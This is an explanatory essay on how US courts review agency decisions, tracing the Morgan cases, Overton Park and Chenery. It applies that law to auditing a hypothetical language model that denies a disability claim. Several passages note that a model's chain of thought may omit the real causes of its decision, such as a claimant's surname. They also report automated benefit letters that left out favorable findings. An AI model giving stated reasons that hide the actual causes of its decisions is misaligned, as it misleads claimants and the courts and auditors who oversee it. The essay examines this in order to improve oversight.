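# Judging Decisions by the Record or by the Mind Behind Them: the Morgan and Overton Park Rule, and the Auditing of AI Decisions

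## What a reviewing court looks at, and what an AI auditor can look at

An American court reviewing a federal agency's decision judges it on the reasons the agency gave and the material the agency had at the time. The court does not normally question the officials about what they were thinking. Lawyers trace this rule to *United States v. Morgan* (1941) and *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). In *Overton Park*, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule, with an exception for cases where a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith.

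People who audit the decisions of AI systems face a similar choice. They can test a system's answers and read the stored records of its work, or they can try to examine the computation inside it. The second option is at least partly available with software, though it barely exists with a human official, so the old legal rule now interests people outside administrative law. Agencies already use AI systems. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory for 2025 that lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies class 445 as "high-impact".

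### Agencies and the 1946 Act

A federal agency is a part of the United States government that does work Congress has assigned to it by statute. Examples include the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, and the Environmental Protection Agency. The *Administrative Procedure Act* defines the term more broadly than everyday usage does, covering "each authority of the Government of the United States" except Congress, the courts, the governments of the territories and the District of Columbia, and some military bodies. Agencies write rules that bind the public, decide individual cases (who gets a benefit or a license) and bring enforcement actions.

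Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) in 1946, after the New Deal had greatly enlarged the number and powers of agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes it as the first government-wide attempt to systematize what agencies do. The Act sets default procedures for agencies and lets people harmed by an agency sue it in federal court.

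Section 706 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code lists the grounds on which a court must "hold unlawful and set aside" an agency's action. They include violating the Constitution, exceeding the agency's powers and skipping a required procedure. Two others concern factual support and apply only in particular kinds of proceeding. The ground that matters most here covers action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with ...".

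Courts decide whether an agency's decision was "capricious" by examining its written reasoning, though the word suggests a state of mind. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). According to the Congressional Research Service, judges applying it ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave an explanation with a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", not whether they would have made the same choice. An agency fails if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view.

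What courts require of an agency's reasoning varies a good deal from case to case. In *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), the Supreme Court threw out an immigration board's policy on who could seek relief from deportation because the policy depended on a comparison of statutory provisions that was irrelevant to whether a person should be deported. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the agency had probably failed to answer one significant public comment. But an agency that changes its policy only has to give a reasoned explanation for the change. It need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

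A court must also judge an agency's action solely on the grounds the agency gave. If those grounds are poor, the court cannot uphold the action for a better reason that the judge thinks of. But it will uphold a badly written decision if it can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning.

### The record, the presumption and remand

The administrative record is the material the agency had before it when it decided, together with the reasons it gave at the time. Under section 706, the court reviews "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party". After a formal hearing, the agency must support its decision from the closed hearing record. In informal proceedings, the Congressional Research Service notes, it can rely on any evidence it had when it decided. In both cases, the agency under review compiles the record, which is the main evidence for the review.

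Courts begin with a presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials did their duty properly, which puts a challenger at a disadvantage. In *Overton Park*, the Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a Memphis park. The U.S. Supreme Court said that his decision deserved the presumption, but that this did not shield it from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review".

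If the agency's explanation is inadequate, the court usually remands the decision, which means sending it back to the agency to explain or decide again. Sometimes the court also cancels the decision. A remand is a modest victory for the challenger, since the agency may reach the same result again with better reasons.

### A disability claim, denied by an official

In a hypothetical case, a 52-year-old warehouse worker applies for disability benefits after a spinal injury. Her file contains her work history, two sets of scans, a letter in which her own doctor writes that she cannot sit for more than an hour, and a report by a consulting physician who thinks she could do a desk job. Each state has an agency that develops the medical evidence and makes the first decision, according to the National Academies' *Disability Adjudication Policy* (2026). An examiner at her state's agency denies the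 claim.

He has to explain his decision. The Social Security Administration's *Compilation of the Social Security Laws* requires an unfavorable disability decision to discuss the evidence and state the determination and the reasons for it in understandable language. The agency's staff instructions, *DI 26530.001 General*, call for a notice that is "brief, informal and not technical". The stated reason in the worker's notice is that the scans fit the consultant's report better than her doctor's letter, and that she can do seated work.

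She may ask for a hearing within sixty days, and if she loses there too, she can eventually sue. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit (1978) held that section 405(g) of Title 42 controls review of disability denials, so her suit would not be an ordinary APA case, though its structure would be much the same. The court rules on the pleadings and the transcript of the record, and it has no authority to rule without considering that transcript. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Order Regarding Filing of Social Security Transcripts* (2011) quotes the requirement that the Commissioner of Social Security file a certified copy, including the evidence behind the findings. The court then asks whether "substantial evidence" supports those findings, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. According to the Congressional Research Service, that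 test requires about as much support as arbitrary-and-capricious review.

A notice can reveal little about the thinking behind it, and this was true long before language models. In *Adams v. Califano*, a 1979 case, a computer had assembled some of the denial notices from stock paragraphs that the state examiner picked by code number. One plaintiff, Letcher Adams, received a notice built from four such codes, which included an assurance that the evidence in his case had been thoroughly evaluated.

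### Three meanings of "why"

Somebody who asks why the examiner denied the warehouse worker's claim could be asking for any of three things.

One is the justification, the reason that would make the denial correct. If the scans support the consultant, that is a justification even if the examiner never opened them. A justification depends on the file and the law.

Another is his motive, the actual reason he decided as he did. He may have weighed the scans. He may instead have had forty files to close by Friday, or have seen so many letters from that doctor that he had stopped believing them. If the notice cites the scans but the real reason was the deadline, the stated reason is a pretext.

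The result also has a cause, meaning everything that made it come out as it did. This includes the examiner's motives, but also things he never noticed, such as the consultant's report lying on top of the file or page 140 being missing. He could answer every question about the case honestly and still leave these out.

In ordinary review, a court assesses the agency's own justification for its decision, not one supplied by the judge. In *Overton Park*, the reviewing court had to be able to find that the Secretary "could have reasonably believed" there was no feasible alternative to the park route, or that the alternatives raised unique problems. A court can decide from the file what he *could* have believed, but the file may not show what he did believe.

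The distinction between reviewing the record and reviewing the agency's actual reasoning is not perfectly sharp. The U.S. Supreme Court also told lower courts to consider whether the decision "was based on a consideration of the relevant factors", and the *State Farm* test concerns what the agency "relied on". Read literally, both standards are about the agency's actual reasons, not what would have been a good reason. Courts still mostly apply them from the written record. They presume regularity and treat the stated reason as the real one unless they have cause to doubt it. Remand fits this approach well because an agency can repair a bad explanation by writing a better one, though it is much less obvious that it can repair a bad motive that way.

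Caputo traces how the law came to rely on written records. Agencies existed because their experts could handle problems that judges and legislators could not, and for the same reason judges and legislators could not easily check the experts' work. Requirements to keep records, give reasons and disclose information let a generalist review a decision without redoing it. But on his account, review also came to rely more and more on procedural proxies for substance.

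### The same claim, denied by a language model

Now suppose the examiner is software. This part of the example is hypothetical, but software is already involved in the reasons given for decisions, even where a person decides. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that an official at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a different disability program, told Congress that a trained employee decides every claim and that AI only supports the work. The same article mentions an inspector general's finding that 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters omitted favorable findings and summarized the evidence incompletely. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a Social Security project, under way since October 2024, that would use AI to flag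 possible problems in the rationales for disability decisions.

What an auditor can inspect depends on the type of software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. It separates two types only where the technical difference changes what somebody can do, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic. In a hand-coded system, programmers write the decision rules and an auditor can read them, but reading them may not be enough. The paper gives the example of a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral but may catch women on maternity leave.

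A language model is a general-purpose system and has no such rule in it. It is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training it on examples. It takes in text and produces text in short pieces, one at a time. Here the input would be the agency's instructions and the worker's file, and the output would be the denial and the notice. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, called the chain of thought. A log is the stored record of all this, including the inputs, the outputs, the version of the model, and any tools it used, such as a database search.

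For each piece of text it produces, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which make up the internal computation behind the output. The activations are specific to this worker's file, unlike the weights, which are the same for every claimant. Operators do not usually keep the activations, but someone who has the weights and a complete log can approximately recover them by running the same text through the model again. Interpretability is the set of methods for finding out what these numbers represent and do.

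If the model denies the claim and produces the examiner's notice word for word, the justification is the same, because the file, the law and the stated reason are the same. Whether a model has motives is open to dispute, but its decision certainly has causes. A phrase about the backlog in the agency's instructions may have affected the result, as may the worker's surname or the position of the doctor's letter in the middle of a very long input. None of these causes has to appear in the chain of thought.

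The evidence about "why" in the two cases looks like this:

| Kind of evidence | Official's denial | Who holds it | Model's denial | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file | Scans, letters, work history | Agency | The same, plus the instructions to the model | Agency |
| Stated reason | The notice | Agency and claimant | The notice | Agency and claimant |
| Working notes | Worksheets, drafts, emails | Agency | Chain of thought and the rest of the log | Agency or vendor, if either kept it |
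| Later questioning | The examiner's testimony | The examiner | Fresh answers from the model | Anyone with access to the model |
| Behavior in other cases | His past decisions | Agency | Past decisions, and new runs on altered files | Agency, and anyone with access to the model |
| Inner workings | His brain | No one, in usable form | Weights and activations | Vendor, or an agency that runs the model itself |

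Questioning a model later gives weaker evidence about its decision than the table may suggest. The examiner remembers something of the case, however selectively. A model questioned a month later ordinarily has no memory of the earlier run, and its answer comes from a new computation. But the auditor can rerun the model, changing only the surname, to see whether the denial stands, which isn't possible with an examiner, who can't forget the file and decide it afresh.

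The last column would worry a litigator. Social Security can certify a transcript because it holds the transcript. If it rents a model, the company that owns the model holds the weights, and that company may not be a party to the case. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that scholars already disagree about whether the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it should answer for such a decision.

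Caputo would address part of the problem by adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the record, with documents on the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system an agency used in reaching a decision. A court would learn a fair amount about the model from these documents, but less about why this worker lost. He also suggests, in what he labels speculation, that interpretability and related research may one day allow a kind of verification that was never possible with human administrators. Courts have long generally declined to examine officials' minds, which suggests that reviewers should not automatically want such verification even if it becomes possible. Which of these kinds of evidence should a reviewer be allowed, or required, to use?

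## Testimony from the decision-maker: the Morgan cases

The most direct way to find out why an official made a decision is to question him under oath. When American courts refuse to allow this, they cite the last of four Supreme Court decisions in a dispute over the cost of selling livestock in Kansas City. The Court said in 1936 that the official had to consider the evidence himself, but in the last decision, in 1941, it said that nobody should have questioned him about how he had done so.

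### The stockyard rates and the duty to hear

The dispute was between the Department of Agriculture and the market agencies, firms that bought and sold livestock on commission at the Kansas City Stock Yards. Under the Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921, the Secretary of Agriculture could cap what they charged, but only after a "full hearing". The department opened an inquiry in April 1930. Two rounds of evidence produced about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits. Henry Wallace became Secretary in March 1933, after the evidence had been gathered. His Assistant Secretary, Rexford Tugwell, heard the oral argument that month, and in June Wallace signed an order cutting the rates.

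The agencies brought fifty suits and kept charging the old rates while the district court impounded the difference. By late 1937 the impounded money had passed half a million dollars, which is a large part of why the parties were still litigating a 1933 order in 1941.

One of the agencies' complaints was that Wallace had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not considered their arguments, and knew the case only from private conversations with his staff. The district court struck this claim out, so they had no chance to prove it. In the US Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes held that they should have had that chance. Wallace had recited "careful consideration of the entire record" in his order, but Hughes refused to treat the recital as conclusive. If it were, he wrote, an official could defeat the statute's conditions "by mere assertion".

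Hughes also explained why the Secretary had to consider the evidence himself. Courts treat the Secretary's findings of fact as final when he acts within his powers because they assume he looked at the evidence and conscientiously reached the conclusion he thought it justified. If he did not, evidence that supports the findings does not make up for it. The duty was personal and "akin to that of a judge", and Hughes summarized it as "The one who decides must hear", which lawyers still quote.

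The requirement to "hear" allowed an examiner to take the evidence, subordinates to sift and analyze it, and the parties to argue in writing. But the officer who made the decision had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified it.

### An unfair hearing, and a fund to divide

When *Morgan v. United States* returned to the district court, Otis took the main question to be whether the Secretary had given the agencies the hearing the law required. Wallace answered written questions and testified, as did several of his assistants.

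*Morgan v. United States* (1938) recounts the Secretary of Agriculture's testimony. He never read the whole record, but sampled it now and then "to get its drift". He thought the market agencies' briefs probably held the gist of the evidence, so he read those at home, along with a transcript of the oral argument. He held several conferences with the department's Solicitor and with officials of its Bureau of Animal Industry, which had drafted 180 findings. He then accepted the findings, with changes to some rates. When a lawyer asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said that it represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the Bureau's men.

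The agencies argued that reacting independently to somebody else's findings is not weighing the evidence. The government's lawyers, led by Solicitor General Robert Jackson, replied that no court had ever overturned a decision because an official had thought too little about it after hearing full argument. They said a challenger could attack the findings only by showing that the evidence did not support them.

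Hughes accepted part of the government's argument. He wrote that it was not a court's job to examine the Secretary's "mental processes" "if he gave the hearing which the law required". The Court would assume that Wallace had understood the evidence well enough. But the Court cancelled the order because the agencies had never had a reasonable opportunity to learn what the government was claiming. The government had filed no brief, and its oral argument was general. The agencies first saw the 180 findings when they received the final order, and the Bureau that drafted the findings had also conducted the case against the agencies.

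A challenger could have established most of this without questioning Wallace, but the Court still used his testimony. Within about five weeks of declining to probe his thinking, it denied the government's request for a rehearing in a short opinion that relied on his "frank disclosure" that he had not made the necessary findings from his own consideration of the evidence.

The third decision, *U.S. v. Morgan* (1939), was about the money. Wallace had reopened the proceeding to work out what rates would have been reasonable between 1933 and 1937, but the district court ordered the fund paid to the agencies before he finished. The US Supreme Court reversed that order and told the district court to hold the fund until Wallace had ruled. A month later, he issued a new order that set rates at the same level as in 1933.

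### The 1941 decision

The district court held, two to one, that the new order was invalid, and it again awarded the money to the agencies. Over the government's objection, it had let the agencies take Wallace's deposition, meaning sworn questioning before trial, and he then appeared at the trial. Lawyers questioned him at length about how he had reached his conclusions, how and to what extent he had studied the record, and what he had discussed with subordinates. They emphasized a memorandum that Wallace had disregarded, in which one of his officials, after reading the proposed order, urged points in the agencies' favor.

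Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the US Supreme Court, upheld the order and addressed the questioning of Wallace at the end of his opinion. He said Wallace had dealt with the enormous record much as judges do, but "should never have been subjected to this examination". Frankfurter reasoned that the rate proceeding resembled a judicial one, that examining a judge in this way "would be destructive of judicial responsibility", and that the administrative process deserved the same respect.

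Frankfurter's influential passage has a thin basis. He introduced it as a matter "not touching the validity of the order", so the result did not depend on it. He also quoted the 1938 sentence about mental processes without its second half, the condition that the Secretary had given the hearing the law required. The omission turned a statement about what courts should do after a proper hearing into a general one.

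The justices still had to decide whether Wallace had considered what happened at the market after 1933. Frankfurter relied on the findings, which discussed the fall in livestock numbers and the growth of deliveries by truck, and concluded that Wallace had "duly weighed" these changes. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, thought Wallace plainly had not, because the new order kept the old rates exactly and, with one immaterial exception, every cost finding to the fourth decimal place. Both men were inferring from documents what Wallace had considered, and Roberts's inference seems at least as good as Frankfurter's.

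The agencies also said Wallace was biased. After the 1938 decision he had written an angry letter to the *New York Times*, which a web page on *The Charlotte News* reproduces. In it he complained of the Court's "cloudy phraseology" and said farmers had lost more than $700,000 so that the Court could send a warning to agencies like his. When the agencies asked him to step aside, he denied in writing that he was biased. He said he had wrongly assumed the decision meant returning the money, but had not prejudged the rates. He added that he might have withdrawn for expediency if the agencies had not also been arguing that only the Secretary could make the order.

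Frankfurter rejected the claim. Holding strong views about a dispute, and even publishing them, did not make Wallace unfit to decide it, any more than ruling on the case three times had disqualified the judges below. Cabinet officers are not "flabby creatures", he wrote, and courts assume that they can judge a case fairly on its own facts. This is the presumption of regularity applied to an official's state of mind. Frankfurter also called Wallace's written denial "patently sincere", though he said the letter had not required one. He accepted this written account of Wallace's thinking a few paragraphs before saying that lawyers should not have questioned Wallace about it in court.

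### Judges, jurors and officials

The comparison with judges goes back to *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904), a dispute over a leather merchant's estate. A New York court had already ruled on the estate, and in a later federal suit it mattered exactly what that judgment had settled, including whether the judge had ruled on the validity of releases that some of the heirs had signed. The judge testified about this six years after his ruling, but the Supreme Court held that courts could not receive such testimony. Justice David Brewer reasoned that people rely on a judgment as a formal record, and that courts should hear evidence only of open facts that both sides can contest, which excludes a judge's memory of what he had in mind.

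Three years later the Court extended the rule to officials who were not judges. Lawyers in *Chicago, B. & QR Co. v. Babcock* had cross-examined members of a Nebraska board about how they valued railroads for tax. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that this attacked the board's judgment by exhibiting "the confusion of the members' minds". He relied on *Fayerweather* and on older rules for arbitrators and jurors. In *Mattox v. United States* (1892), the Court had applied the juror rule to bar testimony about what lay in one juror's "personal consciousness", but had allowed evidence of an overt act that all the jurors could have known about.

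*Fayerweather* and *Babcock* fit Wallace's case imperfectly. In both, someone wanted to use testimony in a second lawsuit to undo or limit a decision meant to be final, whereas the market agencies were using the suit that Congress had provided for reviewing the Secretary's order. Holmes could have answered that jurors cannot testify to their motives even on a motion for a new trial in the same case. But Wallace, unlike jurors, worked with the staff who prosecuted.

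### A duty that almost nobody may check

The combined result of the 1936 and 1941 decisions is odd, because the Secretary must personally consider the evidence but a challenger may not ask him whether he did.

The 1938 opinion suggests one way to reconcile them: a court could ask only whether the official gave the required hearing. Questions about whether he received the briefs or gave the other side the proposed findings would be proper because they concern acts, but questions about how he weighed the briefs would not. This is close to the line in *Mattox*, and it would leave the 1936 duty with some force.

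Frankfurter, however, condemned more than questions about how Wallace weighed the evidence. His description of the improper examination includes "the manner and extent" of Wallace's study of the record. Opening a file is an act, and the agencies' 1936 allegation concerned exactly that kind of conduct. After 1941, a challenger who suspects that the Secretary read nothing has to prove it from documents or another witness, and an official who reads nothing does not usually write that down. Hughes had warned that mere assertion could defeat the statute, and an official is well placed to defeat it that way when his order recites careful consideration and nobody may question him.

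One can still defend the combination. Some legal duties bind mostly through conscience and office routine, and a Secretary who knows that he must appraise the evidence may well behave differently even if nobody can question him. The 1938 decision also provided a procedural substitute for questioning him. If the parties can see the proposed findings and answer them, a careless decision-maker is more likely to learn of his mistakes before he signs. By his own account, Wallace had ordered in 1936 that the parties receive proposed orders at least twenty days before oral argument. That order probably helped later litigants more than a right to cross-examine him would have.

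### The reasons for the bar

Judges have given at least five reasons for refusing to question officials about their thinking. They wrote all five with human officials in mind, and whether the reasons also apply to machines is a separate question.

Frankfurter justified the rule by respect between branches. Courts and agencies are "collaborative instrumentalities of justice", he wrote, repeating a phrase from the 1939 decision, and each should respect the other's independence. Questioning the Secretary differs in kind from cancelling his order, though cancellation may seem a far greater intrusion. Congress gave the judgment about rates to the Secretary, and a court that checks his order for legal error leaves that judgment with him. Frankfurter warned that even re-examining the findings in detail against the printed record would go a long way toward moving the contest into the courts. Cross-examining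 the Secretary about each inference would move it further.

Later judges defend the rule by stressing candor. Curtin (1988), in *United States v. Hooker Chemicals & Plastics Corp*, quotes Judge Harold Greene's 1981 ruling in the government's case against AT&T. Greene refused to let the company question members of the Federal Communications Commission about the reasons for the Commission's decisions, because he feared that disclosure would inhibit the frank discussion that government needs. This argument is stronger for advice than for thoughts that an official never voiced. A junior official may soften a memorandum if he expects to see it in court, but unvoiced thoughts were never part of a discussion that disclosure could inhibit.

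That objection came up in *Hooker*, the litigation over chemical waste at Love Canal in Niagara Falls. Occidental Chemical wanted to ask two New York health commissioners whether anything besides health and safety lay behind the state's declaration of an emergency. John Sexton, the court-appointed special master for such disputes, found that the need for candor did not justify protecting unspoken thoughts unconditionally. He still protected an official's thinking before the decision, but not the views the official held afterward. He considered this protection necessary to complement the privilege for written and spoken advice, because an official who had to describe his reactions to a memorandum would soon be describing the memorandum. Sexton reviewed forty disputed instances and found the questions privileged in eleven.

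Sexton also pointed out that there are "literally dozens" of kinds of lawsuit in which courts routinely examine what officials were thinking. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a teacher claimed that a school board had refused to rehire him because of something he had said, so the case depended on the board's motive. Sexton concluded that the rule from the 1941 decision, in its pure form, belongs in cases where a court is reviewing an administrative decision. This seems right, and it considerably narrows what the five reasons can establish, because courts could not allow officials to be questioned in employment cases if such questioning were always ruinous to government.

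A more practical worry is the burden on officials. In *Lederman v. New York City Department of Parks and Recreation* (2013), where the plaintiffs wanted to depose Mayor Michael Bloomberg, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted that senior officials have greater duties and less time than other witnesses. Anyone who sues over a department's policy could ask to depose the department's head. A critic can answer that this burden justifies short depositions, written questions or asking a deputy first, and that a busy schedule is no reason to protect a junior examiner. The present rule partly reflects this objection, since it is strictest for the most senior officials.

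A fourth reason is that testimony about one's own motives is unreliable. Brewer and Holmes both came close to saying this. One objection is that courts hear unreliable testimony every day and let the judge or jury discount it. Brewer would reply that other witnesses can contradict ordinary testimony, but nobody else could observe what the official was thinking.

The last reason is that an agency's decision belongs to the institution. In the AT&T case, Greene accepted that the Commission acts officially only through its orders, rules and policy statements, so one commissioner's later understanding of a decision was irrelevant. Wallace, likewise, could report only his reactions to much of the reasoning behind the 1933 order, because it had taken place in the Bureau of Animal Industry. But in the 1936 decision, Hughes rejected the idea that Congress had given the power to the department as a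 body and wrote that the duty to weigh evidence is "not an impersonal obligation". The two positions are hard to reconcile unless the statute makes one person responsible for reasoning that many people do. If so, the Secretary's testimony is incomplete evidence of the reasons for the order, but still the best evidence of his own contribution.

### How well people report their own motives

Wallace's statements show how a decision-maker's account of a decision can change. Under oath, he described his conclusion as a reaction to the Bureau's findings. In a letter written eight days after the Supreme Court faulted him for adopting those findings, he said that he had conferred with the Bureau and the Solicitor's lawyers, that their opinions did not agree, and that he had "arrived at an independent opinion of my own". Both statements may be true, but the emphasis shifted in his favor.

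Psychologists have tested whether even honest people know why they chose as they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the classic paper. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a store judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The further right a pair was, the more people chose it. From left to right, the shares were 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behavior much as an onlooker would, from general theories about what usually causes such behavior.

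Critics objected that this claim was too strong. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) argued that Nisbett and Wilson had set a standard of self-knowledge that participants could hardly meet, because each person saw only one version of the situation and the effect appeared only across the group. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and, finding no difference, settled on one of the last pairs they handled. If so, they were not responding to position, and were not really mistaken to deny its influence.

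Later work avoids some of these problems by swapping what a person chose after they have chosen it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed about 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent on the most generous count. Most of those who missed a swap gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made, and some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

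The experiment shows that people will sincerely explain a choice they did not make. It does not show that reasons are generally invented afterwards, because people's explanations of choices they did make could still be accurate. The faces were also fairly similar, and participants had nothing at stake. A follow-up by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) partly addresses the lack of stakes. They had 160 people fill in a survey on moral questions and secretly reversed two of the statements people had rated. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the reversals, and many then argued for the opposite of the view they had marked.

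It is uncertain how much of this applies to a rate order. Wallace spent far longer on his decision than people spend choosing stockings, and he had drafts and briefs to remind him. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people's reports are much more trustworthy when they describe what they are attending to as they work than when they explain their reasons later. An official's notes made during the decision would therefore be better evidence than his deposition years afterwards.

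The psychology moderately supports the argument that officials' testimony about their own reasons is unreliable. It justifies doubting a sincere answer to "why did you do it?", but it is a weak reason to refuse to ask whether the official read the briefs or whom he met. The same doubt applies to the written decision, because the reasons in an order are also a self-report. They are usually prepared more carefully, with lawyers involved, but signing them does not give an official better access to his own motives. Record-based review still works because a court can test whether the stated reason justifies the decision without believing that it was the cause.

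### Deposing a senior official now

In addition to the bad-faith exception in *Overton Park*, the lower courts have developed a test for when senior officials can be made to testify. In *Simplex Time Recorder v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit said that top executive officials should not have to testify about their reasons for official action "absent extraordinary circumstances".

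Courts word the test differently. In *Lederman*, the Second Circuit said a deposition could be justified if, for example, the official has unique first-hand knowledge or the party cannot get the information in a less burdensome way. The Ninth Circuit required more in *In re U.S. Department of Education* (2022). Borrowers who said their colleges had defrauded them wanted to depose Betsy DeVos, the former Secretary of Education, after her department stopped deciding their applications for loan relief for eighteen months and then sent out form denials. Judge William Alsup, a federal district judge in California, allowed the deposition, but a divided appeals panel blocked it. The panel required the borrowers to show that the agency had acted in bad faith, that the Secretary's information was essential to the case, and that they could not obtain it in any other way. It found that they had not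 shown the last two. The panel applied this test even though DeVos had left office.

Before deposing the decision-maker, a challenger must usually go through the documents and the subordinates and have evidence that the decision-maker acted in bad faith. A challenger who has that much evidence may no longer need the deposition.

An official can lose some of this protection by volunteering evidence. In 2025 unions and other groups sued the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, claiming that it had unlawfully directed other agencies to dismiss probationary employees. Its acting director, Charles Ezell, swore in a written declaration that the office had given no such direction. Alsup, who had this case as well, ordered him to appear for cross-examination. On March 10 he refused the government's request to cancel the order, reasoning that Ezell could not offer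 sworn evidence and then decline to answer questions about it. The government withdrew the declaration and Ezell did not appear. Three days later Alsup ordered several agencies to reinstate the employees. The Supreme Court paused that order in April because it doubted that the nonprofit groups whose claims supported the order had standing to sue. The questions for Ezell would have mainly concerned what his office had told other agencies to do, which is closer to the overt acts of *Mattox* than to the weighing of evidence that lawyers had asked Wallace to describe.

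## The record made when the decision was taken: Overton Park and Camp v. Pitts

Courts that refuse to question an official must rely on what his agency wrote down. In 1941 Justice Frankfurter wrote that lawyers should never have examined Henry Wallace, and two years later he wrote the leading opinion on an agency's written reasons.

### An order stands on the agency's own reasons

*SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) concerned the reorganization of a utility holding company. Its managers had bought preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering the plan, expecting to exchange it for shares in the new company. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let them exchange the stock on the same terms as other holders. It said judges had long forbidden people in a position of trust to deal in this way. Frankfurter reviewed the judges' decisions and concluded that they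 had established no such rule. The government's lawyers also argued that the SEC's experience with reorganizations justified the restriction. Frankfurter would not uphold the order on that ground, because the SEC had not relied on it.

The SEC reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time relying on its experience and the purposes of the statute. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the order. Justice Robert Jackson, who as Solicitor General had defended Wallace in 1938, dissented, objecting that the Court was now upholding the same order it had struck down four years earlier.

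The managers won in 1943 and got nothing for it, so his irritation is easy to share. But Congress had given this decision to the SEC, and a court that supplied the missing reason would have been deciding in the SEC's place, without knowing whether the commissioners accepted that reason. The *Chenery* rule controls who must give the reason and when, but it does not test whether the reason is sincere. The Court did not ask whether experience had really persuaded the commissioners the second time or whether they just wanted to keep their result.

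A reason that an agency or its lawyers first offer after the decision is a post hoc rationalization. Courts distrust these reasons partly because they are easy to produce. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court construes Parkland Statutes* (1971) notes that one can always find such a reason for an action the agency took on legally irrelevant grounds. It also notes that many agencies are committed to a mission, such as building highways.

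### A road through a park

In *Overton Park*, the government had given no reasons at the time for the decision it later had to defend. Section 4(f) of a 1966 statute barred the Secretary of Transportation from approving a road through a public park unless there was "no feasible and prudent alternative" and the plan included every possible measure to limit the harm. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Section 4(F)* traces the provision to Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas, who objected when planners routed a San Antonio freeway through parkland to avoid the greater disruption of taking homes and businesses.

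Overton Park, 342 acres near the center of Memphis, had a zoo, a nine-hole golf course, an outdoor theater and 170 acres of forest. Tennessee wanted to run Interstate 40 across it along the line of a bus road. The highway would destroy 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. The federal government would pay 90 percent of the cost, according to the appeals court's opinion as printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1971). Federal officials had approved the route in 1956 and again in 1966, before Section 4(f) took effect. Secretary Alan Boyd agreed to it in April 1968, and his successor, John Volpe, announced final approval of the route and design in November 1969. Neither announcement included findings, and Volpe did not explain why no other route would do.

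Local residents and conservation groups sued, claiming that Volpe had made no judgment of his own and had simply relied on the Memphis City Council. The government answered with affidavits, written for the lawsuit, which indicated that he had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it. The plaintiffs filed affidavits of their own and asked to question a former Federal Highway Administrator who had taken part in choosing the route. The lower courts refused because they believed the law prohibited probing an official's mental processes. They ruled for the government on the affidavits, without letting the plaintiffs question anyone about its account of Volpe's decision.

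The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in March 1971. Justice Thurgood Marshall first read Section 4(f) strictly. Building a road through a park nearly always costs less and disrupts fewer people, he reasoned, because the public already owns the land and nobody lives there. If Congress had wanted cost and disruption to count as much as preserving the park, it would not have needed the statute. The Secretary could approve the road only if the alternatives presented "unique problems".

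Marshall then considered how a court could tell whether Volpe had met that standard. No statute required formal findings, so their absence did not by itself invalidate the approval. But the affidavits were "merely 'post hoc' rationalizations", not the "whole record" that the APA requires courts to review. The department had a record, but the lower courts had ruled without it. Marshall sent the case back to the district court for review on everything that had been before the Secretary when he decided.

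### The passage on mental processes

Marshall thought the papers might not show which factors Volpe had considered or how he had read the evidence, so he said the district court could order the officials who had taken part "to give testimony explaining their action". But he warned, citing the 1941 *Morgan* decision, that "such inquiry into the mental processes of administrative decisionmakers is usually to be avoided". If the officials made findings "at the same time as the decision", as Wallace had, a court needs "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before making such an inquiry. Volpe had made no formal findings, however, so questioning the decision-makers in person might be "the only way there can be effective judicial review".

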